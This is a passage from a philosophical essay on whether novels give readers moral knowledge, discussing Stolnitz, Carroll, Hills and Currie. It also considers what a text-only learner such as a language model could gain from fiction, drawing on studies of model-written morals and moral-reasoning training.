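3. Nobody learns what they already know.
4. So readers learn nothing from the novel.

Baccarini's example is Dostoyevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, in which a poor former student, Raskolnikov, murders a pawnbroker. If the lesson is that murder is wrong, readers already knew it, and they needed to know it to follow the story.

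Many cognitivists deny that what readers gain from fiction is a general statement. *Can Fiction Offer Moral Truth Beyond Truisms?* locates the gain in how readers use their imagination, moral sense and emotions as they read. This is a fair reply, but anyone who makes it has to say what the gain is and how to tell whether a reader has it.

The claim that readers already know the lesson looks true only when the lesson is stated briefly. In *Pride and Prejudice*, after Darcy slights Elizabeth at a dance, she immediately believes Wickham, a charming officer she hardly knows, when he tells her that Darcy cheated him out of a promised post. She doesn't notice how improper it was to tell a stranger such a story until she reads a letter from Darcy. A fuller lesson might be that people who pride themselves on judging character are easy to deceive with a story that confirms their judgement. Fewer readers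 already know that. Stolnitz could answer that each added detail brings the lesson closer to a plot summary, and a more detailed claim does apply to fewer people. But a lesson can be more detailed than a proverb and still more general than a plot summary, and neither of his two attempts states a lesson of that kind.

Elizabeth is also an example of someone who knows a truism and still has something to learn from it. At a ball, while she still believes Wickham, she asks Darcy whether he ever allows himself to be blinded by prejudice. She knows the truism but doesn't see that it applies to her. Baccarini discusses a similar case from the philosopher Christopher Cowley. A meat-eater may know that the packaged meat at the butcher's was once a harmless animal, and Cowley imagines a vegetarian taking her to a slaughterhouse in the hope that she will see animals differently. Baccarini suggests that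 she may also have already believed that hurting harmless animals is wrong, but never connected the two beliefs. A novel might lead a reader to make this kind of connection, and Carroll bases his own view, clarificationism, on such gains.

Vidmar adds that "readers know this already" is a different complaint from "readers could have learned this elsewhere". The second is no objection, because someone who checks the fridge for milk still learns something, even if she could have asked her sister.

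Conolly and Haydar point out that critics call novels insightful, perceptive or shallow, and that a "trivial insight" is a contradiction in terms. So if Stolnitz is right, critics must either stop using these words or mean something unusual by them. Lamarque takes the second option, saying that Milton's treatment of the Fall in *Paradise Lost* is profound whether or not it is true. Conolly and Haydar reply that readers who don't believe in the Fall can still admire Milton for something true about people, such as the way Adam and Eve's sexuality is bound up with their awareness that they will die. This explains the praise better. But the praise is evidence only that critics think they have found an insight, and the critics of Styron's novel about Nat Turner feared that readers would mistakenly think they had found one. Conolly and Haydar also claim only that good literature displays knowledge,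 which it can do without anyone acquiring that knowledge from it.

### Whether invented events are evidence

The no-evidence argument begins with the premise that knowledge needs evidence. Baccarini points out that a court would ask for evidence before accepting a description of South Africa after apartheid, but J. M. Coetzee offers none for the description in his novel *Disgrace*. Coetzee invented the events, and invented events don't show how real people behave. So a reader who believes a novel's lesson because of the novel doesn't know it, even if it is true. The biologist Jerry Coyne restated the argument in *My article in Quillette* (2025), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, and applied it to philosophy as well. Applying it to philosophy is consistent, but would also rule out the invented cases that moral philosophers rely on.

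Such cases can be evidence for some claims. Suppose someone holds that a person who tells only the truth cannot betray a friend. Joan's story works as a thought experiment that refutes this if what Petra does is possible and is a betrayal, even though neither woman exists. *Partial Evidence* (Shum, 2017) argues that this is legitimate because moral values apply to possible situations as well as actual ones. But Joan's story is not evidence of how often worried colleagues do what Petra did, or of what usually moves them. Much of what people hope to learn from novels is about how people actually behave, and the no-evidence argument still applies to those claims.

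For claims of that kind, Vidmar relies on testimony and treats the novelist as an informant. Austen was a close observer of provincial society, and Dostoyevsky said his years in a Siberian prison had made him sensitive to the nuances of human psychology. Readers shouldn't trust such informants blindly, but experience of life and of literary genres helps readers pick out the reliable ones. Vidmar also suggests novels offer hypotheses, which would answer Stolnitz's question about how many people a lesson covers. *Madame Bovary* describes what an unhappily married woman might do, and readers have to judge for themselves how many would.

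Slugan (2024), in *What Counts as (Evidence of) Narrow Aesthetic Cognitivism*, thinks knowledge of possibilities is easy to acquire, since anyone who knows how dice work knows that a player can roll 3-4-3-2. But nobody can list the motives for betraying a friend the way they can list the faces of a die. Slugan's better objection is to treating novels as testimony, because even realist novelists mix fact with invention and don't mark which is which. Friend thinks that readers can trust Dickens about society but less about science, since he used spontaneous combustion in one of his novels. But to rely on him in this way, a reader must first learn from something other than the novel where he is reliable.

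### Whether a story can defend what it claims

According to the no-argument objection, disputed claims need a defence, and novelists assert or imply them without giving one. Critics who discuss a novel's themes don't supply the missing arguments either, which suggests that truth was never the aim.

Requiring a work to defend its claims is too strict as a general rule, because people learn a great deal from witnesses who don't argue. The requirement is more reasonable for moral claims, which a listener can't settle by checking whether the speaker was there. But even with moral claims, the reader may supply the argument. In *Crime and Punishment*, Raskolnikov reasons that killing a greedy old woman would do more good than harm. Dostoyevsky has the victim's gentle sister walk in, and Raskolnikov kills her too, but the novel doesn't rebut his reasoning step by step. A reader can turn the scene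 into the objection that people who calculate the benefits of a murder tend to leave out what they can't foresee, and can then defend that objection without mentioning the novel.

Dostoyevsky chose to have the pawnbroker's sister walk in on the murder in *Crime and Punishment*, and a novelist with different opinions could have kept her at home. Vidmar's example of contradictory views in literature is *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and *Gone with the Wind*, which give readers very different pictures of slavery. Vidmar replies that philosophers contradict one another too. They do, but philosophers have to answer each other with reasons, as Kant had to answer Hume, whereas Margaret Mitchell could write her novel without answering Harriet Beecher Stowe.

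### Whether readers believe what they read

Even if a novel contains a truth and readers have good grounds for accepting it, they don't know it unless they believe it. Slugan complains that cognitivists mostly take this belief for granted or cite only the studies that suit them. In some experiments, people who had read a story containing the false statement that mental illness is contagious were more likely to agree with it afterwards. But a 2016 meta-analysis by Kurt Braddock and James Dillard, which pooled the results of 74 studies of persuasion by stories, found that non-fictional stories significantly changed beliefs and fictional ones did not. Most of the few long-term studies found that any effect had disappeared.

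Slugan's conclusion that fiction does not impart beliefs goes too far, because a pooled result that isn't significant is also compatible with a small effect, or with one that varies from story to story. He also sets moral knowledge aside, and he notes that in the same meta-analysis fiction did influence attitudes and behaviour. His complaint about method is harder to dismiss, because a philosopher who says that people learn from novels is making a claim about readers and should examine how reading affects some of them. The experiment on mental illness is also awkward for cognitivists, since the belief those readers took from fiction was false.

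### A learner for whom everything is news

Whether a truth is banal depends on who hears it. A text-only learner starts with no knowledge, so it would have to learn that pride keeps people apart, and even that insults hurt. Novels may be a good source of such truths, because people seldom state what everyone knows, while novelists have to show characters acting on it. But this advantage is short-lived because, as Vidmar points out, readers need to bring some moral knowledge to a novel in order to gain more. A learner that could follow Raskolnikov's guilt would already have learned that murder is wrong, probably from thousands of other texts. By the time it could read Austen well, it would find Stolnitz's sentence as banal as anyone else does.

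The no-evidence argument, however, becomes harder to answer. Harold explains that Kivy's reader can test a novel against other people's testimony as well as her own life, but a text-only learner has only the testimony. Shum thinks that literature is better at suggesting moral views than at justifying them, and that practical experience is an extremely important check. He also warns against trusting a substitute merely because nothing better is available. For example, someone who needs −5 dioptre lenses and breaks her glasses in the street is right to put on an old −2 pair, but she shouldn't trust what she sees as much as she would with the right pair.

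For some questions, written accounts are a good enough substitute for experience. Baccarini compares *Triumph of the Will*, a film that glorifies Hitler, with Charlie Chaplin's *The Great Dictator*, which mocks him. Viewers can decide between them by drawing on what they know about Nazism and its consequences. Nearly all viewers today learned this from histories, trial records and survivors' accounts, which a text-only learner could read too.

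Comparing texts helps more when the texts are independent. Suppose a learner gives even odds to the claim that people betrayed by a friend usually blame themselves first. Suppose also that a novelist is three times as likely to portray this if the claim is true as if it is false. One such portrayal raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Portrayals by five novelists who had each observed it for themselves would raise the odds to 3⁵, or 243 to 1, a probability of over 99%. But if four of them had taken the idea from the first, the five novels together would raise the odds only to 3 to 1.

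Novelists do read one another and may repeat one another's mistakes. Diaries, letters and court testimony should therefore often be more useful to a learner than additional novels, since people who write non-fiction have different reasons for getting things wrong. But non-fiction can have a bias that no other text corrects. The historical evidence about Nat Turner's rebellion is scant, as Harold notes, and slaveowners wrote it, so a learner could not safely use it to correct Styron's novel.

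Pretraining rewards only good prediction, so it does not require a model to settle whether Stowe or Mitchell was right about slavery. If the model did compare texts and found that they agreed on a moral question, their agreement would most directly be evidence of what people think, which may differ from what is right.

### Fourteen stories in fourteen languages

Asking for the moral of a story is close to asking Stolnitz's question, and people and models can be asked in the same way. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a country with a different main language, and machine-translated each one into all 14 languages. Three people read each version and each wrote a moral, which gave 588 morals from 588 people. Seven language models did the same task, instructed to answer as a native speaker from the country concerned.

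The researchers turned each moral into a vector and compared the vectors by cosine similarity. When two people wrote about the same story in different languages, their morals had an average similarity of 0.42. Sharing a language raised this by only 0.011, so most of the variation seems to have been between individuals rather than languages. Morals written by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were more similar to people's morals than people's morals were to one another. This can happen when an answer lies near the middle of the range, because a middle answer is closer to most answers than they are to each other.

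Both models' morals also varied much less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o's moral contained the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. For a Korean novel, GPT-4o's Hungarian moral was that selfless love and willingness to sacrifice matter more than survival, while a German reader of the same summary wrote that fate takes strange paths. The models' morals leaned towards widely shared values such as security and benevolence, and away from rarer ones such as power and hedonism. In a survey with over 2,100 paired choices, readers consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to those that people had written, although they also slightly preferred human morals from their own culture to human morals from elsewhere.

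So these models, from 2024 and 2025, mostly produced the common readings, though they may have been able to produce others. Each human moral came from a different person, whereas one model answered for all 14 countries, and a person who had to answer 14 times would repeat herself too. The use of plot summaries also matters, because a summary of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, might well leave out what Elizabeth failed to notice about Wickham, and then a truism may be the best moral anyone could draw. Some of the human morals, such as "Fate always finds you", were no deeper than the models'.

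A loss of variety would still matter, because an unusual reading is sometimes the valuable one. Critics disagree about whether Henry James's ghost story *The Turn of the Screw* is about love and courage defeating the supernatural, or about isolation and suppressed desire causing mental illness. A reader who met only the more popular interpretation could not weigh it against the other. Comparing texts is the learner's best substitute for experience, but it may make this problem worse because it favours views that most writers share. Few texts support a new moral insight at first, as was the case with Hardy's view of Tess in 1891.

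## Does a story give new moral knowledge or clarify old knowledge?

A Victorian reader of *Tess of the d'Urbervilles* probably already believed that people aren't to blame for what others do to them. If she finished the novel convinced that Tess was pure, she may have felt that Hardy had taught her something, but perhaps he only led her to apply that belief to an unmarried mother. Carroll's view, clarificationism, is that stories mostly work like this, deepening and reorganising moral knowledge the audience already has. On the rival acquisition account, stories can give readers new moral knowledge. The difference matters for a text-only learner, which starts with no knowledge to reorganise.

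### What readers bring to a story

Carroll first set out his view in *Art, Narrative, and Moral Understanding* (1998). *The Moral Power of the Narrative* (Leontsini, 2018) lists the positions Carroll opposed. Autonomists hold that morality is irrelevant to art. Platonists suspect all art of doing moral harm, and utopians expect all genuine art to do moral good. Carroll claims only that some stories deepen moral understanding if people engage with them properly.

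Carroll starts from the moral knowledge an audience needs to follow a story. In the film *The Third Man*, Holly Martins discovers that his old friend Harry Lime has been selling diluted penicillin in post-war Vienna, with terrible results for sick children. A viewer who cared nothing for loyalty, or who felt no horror at Lime's trade, would not see why Martins finds it hard to decide whether to help the police. So viewers who follow the film must already know that friendship matters. But anyone who believed that we should always help our friends now has a counterexample, and Carroll counts this as a better understanding of friendship.

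Carroll uses "understanding" to mean the ability to use what one knows. Baccarini quotes him describing it as "refining what we already know". A story can connect beliefs that someone has kept apart, or give them a new standard example of a concept. After watching *Born on the Fourth of July*, someone who used to picture a patriot as a man who always supports his country may instead picture Ron Kovic, the wounded veteran who turned against the Vietnam War.

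### The wheel of virtue in *Howards End*

In what Carroll calls a "wheel of virtue," a novelist gives characters the same virtues in different degrees and combinations, and readers compare the characters to refine their concept of what each virtue requires. One of Carroll's examples is Forster's *Howards End* (1910), which contrasts the practical Wilcoxes with the imaginative Schlegels.

Henry Wilcox, a businessman, tells the sisters Margaret and Helen Schlegel that the insurance company employing Leonard Bast, a poor clerk they know, is about to fail. They warn Leonard, who moves to a bank for less pay and then loses that job when the bank cuts its staff. Meanwhile, the insurance company is doing well. Henry denies responsibility. Helen is so angry that she takes Leonard and his wife, who have hardly eaten, across England to confront Henry at his daughter's wedding. Later she offers Leonard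 £5,000, which he refuses. She reinvests the money and ends up slightly richer.

A reader who begins by thinking that practical people are those who get things done might compare Henry, Helen and Margaret and conclude that being practical includes imagining what one's advice will do to whoever takes it. Henry gets things done, but his careless advice leads Leonard to lose his living, because Henry never pictures what it could mean to someone with no savings. Helen can imagine Leonard's situation but has no idea what would help him. Margaret comes closest to being able both to get things done and to imagine another person's situation. She sympathises with Leonard too, but she admits that her fine feelings rest on a private income of £600 a year.

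Carroll thinks it doesn't matter that the cases are invented, because this conclusion is about what a virtue involves. Leontsini raises an objection on Plato's behalf, that philosophers make up their cases to clarify an argument and artists don't. Forster's cases are less tidy than a philosopher's, and like Dostoyevsky, he chose events that suit his view. If the insurance company had failed, readers might have concluded that being practical means knowing which companies are sound.

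### The yellow lunch tickets

Some philosophers think that experiences, including those of art, can change people more deeply than this. Michael DePaul, whose view Baccarini discusses, compares moral sensibility to the eye of a horse trainer, who has watched horses run for years and sees nuances that other people miss. Nobody can live through everything that would train moral sensibility, so DePaul holds that art can substitute for some of those experiences. Cowley, who imagined the visit to the slaughterhouse, thinks the most interesting moral changes come when two people have run out of facts and arguments, and only an experience can change how one of them sees the matter.

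An invented case helps test both accounts. For years a school secretary has handed yellow lunch tickets to pupils whose meals are free and white ones to pupils who pay, because the colours make the bookkeeping easier. She then reads a novel in which a girl tells her friends every day that she isn't hungry, and the narrator eventually mentions a yellow ticket folded in the girl's shoe. The next morning the secretary sees handing out the yellow tickets as humiliating to the pupils who receive them.

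Carroll can explain this easily. The secretary already knew that children notice who is poor and that it is wrong to humiliate a child, but she had never connected these beliefs with the tickets. He gives a similar example, Anne Roiphe's novel *Up the Sandbox*, in which a housewife's fantasies alternate with her daily life. Readers compare her life with her husband's and come to see an arrangement that had seemed normal as unjust.

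But the secretary also has a new belief, that the tickets humiliate children. If it is true and she has good reason to hold it, she has gained knowledge, much as a student who already knows the axioms gains knowledge by proving a theorem. So the two accounts are compatible in her case, because she gained new moral knowledge by clarifying what she already knew. Baccarini stays neutral on whether clarification ever produces new propositions, but it does in this case.

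The accounts describe the case differently if we change what she believed beforehand. Suppose she thought that people are humiliated only when somebody means to humiliate them. Nobody at the school means any harm, so she could consistently say that the girl is only embarrassed. To conclude that the girl is humiliated, she has to change her concept of humiliation, and she could keep her old beliefs without doing so. Carroll would still call this clarification, because it sharpens the criteria for using the concept. But if every revision of a concept counts as clarification, very little moral learning is left for the acquisition account to explain, and Carroll's account becomes true by definition. A young child with no concept of humiliation would be a clearer case of acquisition, though even the child would probably draw on some memory of being laughed at.

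Carroll's account also seems to assume that the knowledge readers bring is mostly sound. Taylor (2009) considers his own approach close to Carroll's, but argues in *Art, Education, and Witness* that people also need to question the habits of seeing they have inherited. In Henry James's *What Maisie Knew*, the young heroine sees a brown-skinned woman as a kind of monkey. Taylor complains that Nussbaum passed over this when she wrote about the novel, and that the novel apparently presents it without criticism. A reader who shares Maisie's habit can follow the scene easily, and also exercises that habit by following it.

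### Why consistency is not enough

The secretary now has three conflicting beliefs: nobody should humiliate children for being poor, the tickets do this, and there is nothing wrong with the tickets. She could resolve the conflict by rejecting the tickets. But she could also decide that the children don't mind, or that a little shame will teach them to work hard.

This is a problem for reflective equilibrium, the method Nussbaum used to defend her reading of James. In the "wide" version, which Baccarini supports, people consider their judgements about particular cases, their moral theories and their relevant background beliefs, and settle on the coherent set they accept most firmly. DePaul calls this the only rational method, since the alternatives are to prefer some other set of beliefs or to be neutral between the two sets. But Baccarini acknowledges that a Nazi could reach such an equilibrium,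 and he would then have reason, given his settled beliefs, to avoid any experience that might make him a liberal.

Baccarini still trusts the method more than sudden changes of vision, because those can make people worse. In an example of Cowley's, a doctor with humanitarian ideals goes to work among ethnic minorities. He is disappointed by what he takes to be their laziness and resentment, and begins to see them as a racist would. To him, this might feel much as the secretary's change felt to her. Baccarini says the doctor could check his new view by comparing real statistics for these communities and his own, asking whether racism fits the rest of his beliefs, and considering whether he is merely hurt because his patients weren't as grateful as he expected. The secretary could look up how many children with yellow tickets miss lunch.

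Checks like these bring in facts that neither the story nor the reader supplied, so they do more than make beliefs agree. Baccarini concludes that art should change people's moral beliefs gradually. That is good advice for the doctor, but less good for someone whose settled beliefs are badly wrong. For a slave-owner, for example, every check might support a large and immediate change.

### Understanding why, or taking someone's word for it

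Suppose that a colleague whose judgement the secretary trusted had simply told her that the tickets were wrong. She might then know that they were. But Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, argues that someone in her position would still lack moral understanding. To understand why the tickets are wrong, the secretary must believe that they are, believe the correct reason, and be able to do six things in suitable circumstances:

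1. follow another person's explanation of why the tickets are wrong;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude that they are wrong from the reason, which might be that children have to display their poverty in order to eat;
4. reach the right conclusion about a similar case from a similar reason, for instance about a teacher who reads out the names of pupils who can't afford a school trip;
5. give the reason when someone tells her that the tickets are wrong;
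6. give the reason in the similar case when someone tells her the conclusion.

The colleague's verdict alone gives her none of these abilities. Hills compares them to knowing how to swim, which people learn by practice and rarely from being told what to do. The abilities also affect how much credit an action deserves. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

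Several philosophers have defended relying on moral testimony. Richard Chappell, in the blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), grants that testimony gives at best knowledge, not understanding, but denies that this makes it bad to rely on, or that people would understand more if they ignored reliable advice. The secretary could stop using the tickets today and work out why later. Karen Jones describes Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising subtle cases. Jones thinks he should believe the women he knows when they call a man sexist and he can't see why. Hills accepts that some people, like Peter, should rely on testimony, but regards it as less than ideal. Julia Markovits argues that even an action based on testimony can deserve full credit, since a patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it acts for a good reason.

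Paulina Sliwa raises a more fundamental objection in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017). She holds that moral understanding is just the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list can't account for the importance of firsthand experience. If Sliwa is right, a woman who once carried a yellow ticket may understand what is wrong with it better than the secretary, even if the secretary explains it more clearly.

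A reader who accepts the moral printed under a fable because the author says so has only testimony. But a novelist who mentions the ticket in the girl's shoe and says no more leaves the reader to draw the conclusion, and drawing conclusions is one of the abilities on Hills's list. In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Kenneth Boyd argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when the hearer cooperates with the speaker rather than merely deferring. Novels that leave the conclusion to the reader seem to fit that description.

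In *Howards End*, Forster builds a crisis around the ability to judge a similar case. Margaret has married Henry and forgiven him for having once had a mistress. When the unmarried Helen becomes pregnant by Leonard, Henry will not let her spend one night in his house. Margaret compares the two cases and asks whether he sees the connection, and he answers that they are different. Readers see the connection at once, but Margaret has just pointed it out to them. Noticing the same hypocrisy in oneself is harder, and one novel gives little practice at it. *Clarifying Moral Understanding* (Nannicelli, 2023) combines Carroll's view with Hills's and applies them to screen stories. Nannicelli expects the influence of stories to build up over time. Even then, the secretary could have all six abilities and still hand out the tickets.

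### How a learner could begin with nothing

A text-only learner can't get its first moral knowledge by clarification, because it has nothing to clarify. Pretraining might supply that first knowledge. If a model has learned from court reports, advice columns and online quarrels how people use "humiliating", a novel could reorganise what it has learned. Learning and clarifying may overlap, since developers mix novels with other text. A novel could help a model learn a concept early in training and refine it later.

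But people reorganise their beliefs partly because they have to act on them. The secretary has to decide whether to hand out yellow tickets tomorrow. Pretraining doesn't put this pressure on a model, which can learn to predict both the administrator who calls the tickets efficient and the pupil who calls them cruel. Post-training can add some of that pressure, because it rewards a model for its own answers.

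### Arguing over Hugo, Austen, Melville and Dostoevsky

In October 2026, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind reported an experiment of this kind in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They trained a small language model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about moral dilemmas from novels, on the premise that a model that argues well is more likely to judge well. A larger model extracted 185 dilemmas from four books: 88 from Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, 39 from *Pride and Prejudice*, 33 from Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* and 25 from *Crime and Punishment*. It also wrote each dilemma in logical form, and a program checked that a person could fulfil either of its two duties but not both. Of the 185 dilemmas, 156 passed.

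The small model had to resolve every dilemma from each of five ethical standpoints, such as Kantian ethics and utilitarianism, for a total of 780 tasks. It wrote eight answers to each task and judged them itself, comparing all 28 pairs in both orders. If its preference changed when the order changed, the pair counted as a tie. Training then made the model more likely to give answers like the winners. The team tested the model before and after training on questions from other sources.

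| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect, hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator of a dispute, whichever party that is | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive without judging any better. It wrote "must" and "should" more often, and "because" and "though" less often. When a larger model rescored the answers, the share of accepted framings still rose, but the figures were different (54.3% to 58.6%), so the direction is more reliable than the level. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the most readily available premise, which is the one in the user's question. If a head teacher presented the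 yellow tickets as an accounting matter, the model might accept that framing and give a firm, consistent answer about accounting.

A model can also reach such consistency without training. With four well-chosen examples in its prompt, the untrained model changed its verdict only 2.1% of the time, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts.

Literature seems to have had little to do with these changes. Training on machine-written dilemmas produced nearly the same gain in consistency and much the same style, so De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues attribute the style to the reward. But this is weak evidence against Carroll. For each dilemma the model received a summary of a few sentences and a short quotation, so it had no cast of characters to compare. The logical check could not express that one duty outweighs another, and only the model itself judged whether a resolution was bad. The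 team trained only one small model and ran each version once.

### Telling competence from performance

A model that gives the same verdict when the options swap places has ignored one irrelevant detail. *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., *Nature*, February 2026) sets a higher standard. It defines moral performance as the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

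The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, explained the proposed tests to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. He said evaluators should write new cases, because models have probably been trained on the familiar ones and the commentary on them. They should also repeat each case in different words and formats, since some models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice. Finally, they should vary the details, both those that matter morally and those that don't. For example, protecting a surprise party may justify lying to one's spouse, but the day of the week makes no difference. May did not believe that AI systems had moral competence in April 2026, though he thought later ones might.

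A competent model should give the same verdict on the lunch tickets if the free ones are green instead of yellow, but a different verdict if every child gets the same colour. A model that condemned every ticket system would fail, even though it would be consistent. This test is close to Hills's requirement that people be able to judge similar cases, and it is harder to fake than an explanation, which a model could produce by imitating explanations it had read.

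Evaluators still have to decide which details matter. Haas and colleagues recognise that morality varies between cultures and suggest that different cultures may need their own tests. But if nobody else in a town had ever found the yellow tickets humiliating, a test based on local opinion would mark the secretary's judgement wrong.

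## Fiction as simulated experience

The school secretary who handed out yellow lunch tickets had never had to carry one. The novel gave her a reason to stop handing them out. She might say it also gave her something closer to experience, because for a few pages she felt what it was like to hide a ticket from friends. If novels can do this, readers can rehearse situations they have never lived through, including many that nobody would choose.

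The philosopher Dorothy Walsh made an early version of this claim in *Literature and Knowledge* (1969), arguing that literature can give knowledge of what an experience is like. Puolakka (2024) defends Walsh's view in *Experiencing Experiences with Literature*, using Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, a novel about a woman who has escaped from slavery. Puolakka thinks Morrison's style can give readers a feel for social death, the condition of people whom their society does not treat as persons. But Puolakka accepts that reading about an experience differs in important ways from having it.

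The psychologist Keith Oatley (1999), in *Why Fiction May be Twice as True as Fact*, describes fiction as a simulation that runs on readers' minds, much as other simulations run on computers. The emotions it produces are the reader's own, and she can understand them better by seeing what causes them. According to the blog OnFiction (2008), people can improve their social skills by reading fiction, just as they can improve their flying in a flight simulator.

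### Running a character on one's own mind

In *Conversation with Greg Currie* (Ichino, 2024), Currie describes imagination as a capacity to take thought and perception "off line", which people use to plan and to work out what others think and want. Reading a novel could use the same capacity. For example, if a novelist told the story of Joan's farewell party from Joan's side, readers might use it to work out what Joan thinks and wants.

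1. The reader learns from the text what Joan believes and wants. Joan knows who spoke to the head teacher, and she wants to get through the evening without crying.
2. The reader adopts these beliefs and aims in pretence.
3. Her own emotions and practical reasoning respond to them. Her face may grow hot, and she may catch herself thinking about how soon she could leave.
4. She takes these reactions as a guide to what the party is like for Joan and what Joan will do next.

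The novelist describes a humiliating situation, but the reader's own mind produces the embarrassment that makes her face hot. The reader doesn't need a theory of humiliation to feel this, just as someone can use a calculator without knowing how it works.

Pretending to believe something is familiar, but it is less obvious that people can pretend to want something. Currie describes a committed Conservative who watches a play about the party's troubles and finds himself longing for the party to lose. He still wants it to win the real election, so Currie concludes that the longing is something like a desire but belongs to the imagination. If Currie is right, a reader can simulate Petra's wish to have Joan's classes without coming to want a colleague's job.

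In a response to Oatley, Reisenzein (2009) pointed out a limit to the comparison with computers. A scientist can inspect a climate simulation's program to find out why it predicts a drought, but readers can't inspect the mental mechanisms that a story activates, so they may get a result without learning what produced it.

### What a flight simulator has and a novel lacks

In *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), Currie doubts that such simulations teach readers much about real people. One reason is that a simulation can be no more accurate than the mind that runs it. A reader who has never cared what colleagues think of her may imagine Joan's evening and feel only slightly awkward. In *Tell me, how does it feel?* (2023), Werner cites the philosopher Heidi Maibom's point that people tend to imagine how they should react to a situation, not how they would. So a reader may be wrongly convinced that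 she would have refused the cake in Joan's place.

Currie used to be more hopeful. In *The Moral Psychology of Fiction* (1996), he accepted that people would learn more reliably by actually pursuing different goals and seeing how things turned out, but pointed out that they would do a great deal of damage in the process. Imagining gives poorer information but does almost no damage. He thought a good novelist could improve that information by keeping in view the parts of a situation that readers would otherwise forget or suppress. But even then he warned that it is often hard to know whether one has imagined something adequately.

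The novelist also controls the inputs to the reader's simulation, and has aims besides accuracy. Werner cites the short-story writer George Saunders, who based a sexist barber on a man from his town. After some weeks Saunders grew unhappy with the story, because a short story needs the possibility of change, and many real men like the barber never change. A reader who simulates such a character can't tell which of the character's feelings came from the real man and which the plot required. Werner concludes that fiction can't reliably teach readers what an experience was like for any real person, though it can teach them what it could be like for someone.

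Novelists can also influence the reader's responses more directly. Gilmore (2022), in *Commentary on Fiction*, imagines a documentary so beautiful that viewers take pleasure in the injustice it records. Their pleasure is a mistake, because the injustice is bad. If the film were fiction, the same pleasure could be part of watching it properly. The hot face at Joan's party may likewise come partly from the rhythm of the sentences, which would not be evidence of how a real party feels.

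Errors of this kind would matter less if something corrected them. Engineers compare flight simulators with real aircraft, which trainees eventually fly. For fiction, Currie says in a passage quoted in Lamarque's review of *Imagining and Knowing*, there is "no evidence to help us decide" how readers' imagined experiences relate to those of people really in such situations. Oatley's account doesn't remove the difficulty. He holds that a simulation has to be coherent before it corresponds to the facts, but a flight simulator could be coherent and still have the wrong figures for lift, and it would then teach pilots to stall the plane.

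Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* shows how hard it is to check a novel's accuracy from the text alone. One critic praised its portrait of Septimus Smith, a traumatised war veteran, as a convincing account of schizophrenic breakdown. Mikkonen (2020), in *On the Cognitive Value of Modernist Narratives*, replies that a convincing portrait can still be wrong, and that Woolf may not have been an expert on schizophrenia. Woolf's own severe breakdowns are some reason to trust her, but readers learn about them from her diaries and biographies, not from the novel.

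Currie adds that novels may make readers overconfident. Readers who get used to being told what characters feel may expect to understand their colleagues as well as they understand Joan.

Defenders of imagination have two main replies. Boyd, in *Learning from Fiction?*, argues that Currie underrates its role in science, where bold ideas often overturn what people had thought secure and may later be overturned themselves. That is true, but scientists also test their ideas, and Currie's complaint is that readers rarely do. Jones and Schoonen, in *Embodied simulation and knowledge of possibilities*, argue that imagination has a built-in check, because a person's body and past dealings with the world limit what she imagines. Someone who pictures herself climbing a wall, for instance, draws on years of using her arms. These limits may keep her accurate about climbing, but it is less clear that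 the body would correct a mistaken idea of how a colleague feels. Kinberg and Levy, in *The Epistemic Imagination Revisited*, reject arguments from such constraints altogether.

Currie's objections therefore hold for a reader who trusts a novel without checking it. They are weaker for the secretary, who can ask a former pupil what carrying the ticket was like. The simulation gives her a guess to check, and without it she might never have thought to ask.

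### Mary's room and the battlefield

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red for the first time, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson used the case to argue that not all truths are physical. It also poses a problem for learning from books what an experience is like, since Mary had every description of colour vision and still had something to learn.

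What Mary learned may not have been a fact. Cath's *Knowing What It Is Like* (2024) sets out David Lewis's proposal that knowing what an experience is like means having the abilities to imagine, remember and recognise it. Descriptions would then not be enough for Mary because such abilities, like the ones on Hills's list, come mostly from practice. This view makes it more plausible that novels can teach what an experience is like, because a simulation is a kind of practice. But Mary couldn't practise imagining red, because she had never had an experience close enough to start from.

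L. A. Paul extended the point to ordinary life in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul holds that "stories, testimony, and theories aren't enough" to teach anyone what a new kind of experience is like, and counts becoming a parent as one. Some of these experiences also change what a person cares about. This is especially awkward for the simulation account, because a childless reader who uses a novel to simulate parenthood has to rely on her present responses, which having a child might change. The reader may feel only horror at the broken nights, even if the novelist gets every detail right.

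Werner answers that seeing red is unlike going to war or raising a child. Seeing red may be an experience with no parts, while a soldier under fire is frightened, tired and worried about a friend at the same time. A reader who has felt each of these can use a soldier's memoir as instructions for combining them in imagination. The philosopher Amy Kind calls this imaginative scaffolding. How well it works depends on how many of the parts the reader has felt, how fully the writer describes them and how closely the reader follows the description. The reader may also lack an essential part, since combat may cause a kind of fear that nobody feels in peacetime.

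Cath grades knowledge of what an experience is like as gold, silver or bronze. Karl Marlantes, who fought in Vietnam, wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* partly for young people thinking of enlisting and for the politicians who might send them to war. Marlantes has gold knowledge, which comes from having had the experience. An ambulance officer who has treated people in shock could gain silver knowledge from the book by building on her own similar experiences. A reader with no similar experience gains only bronze knowledge, which consists of truths about how war feels.

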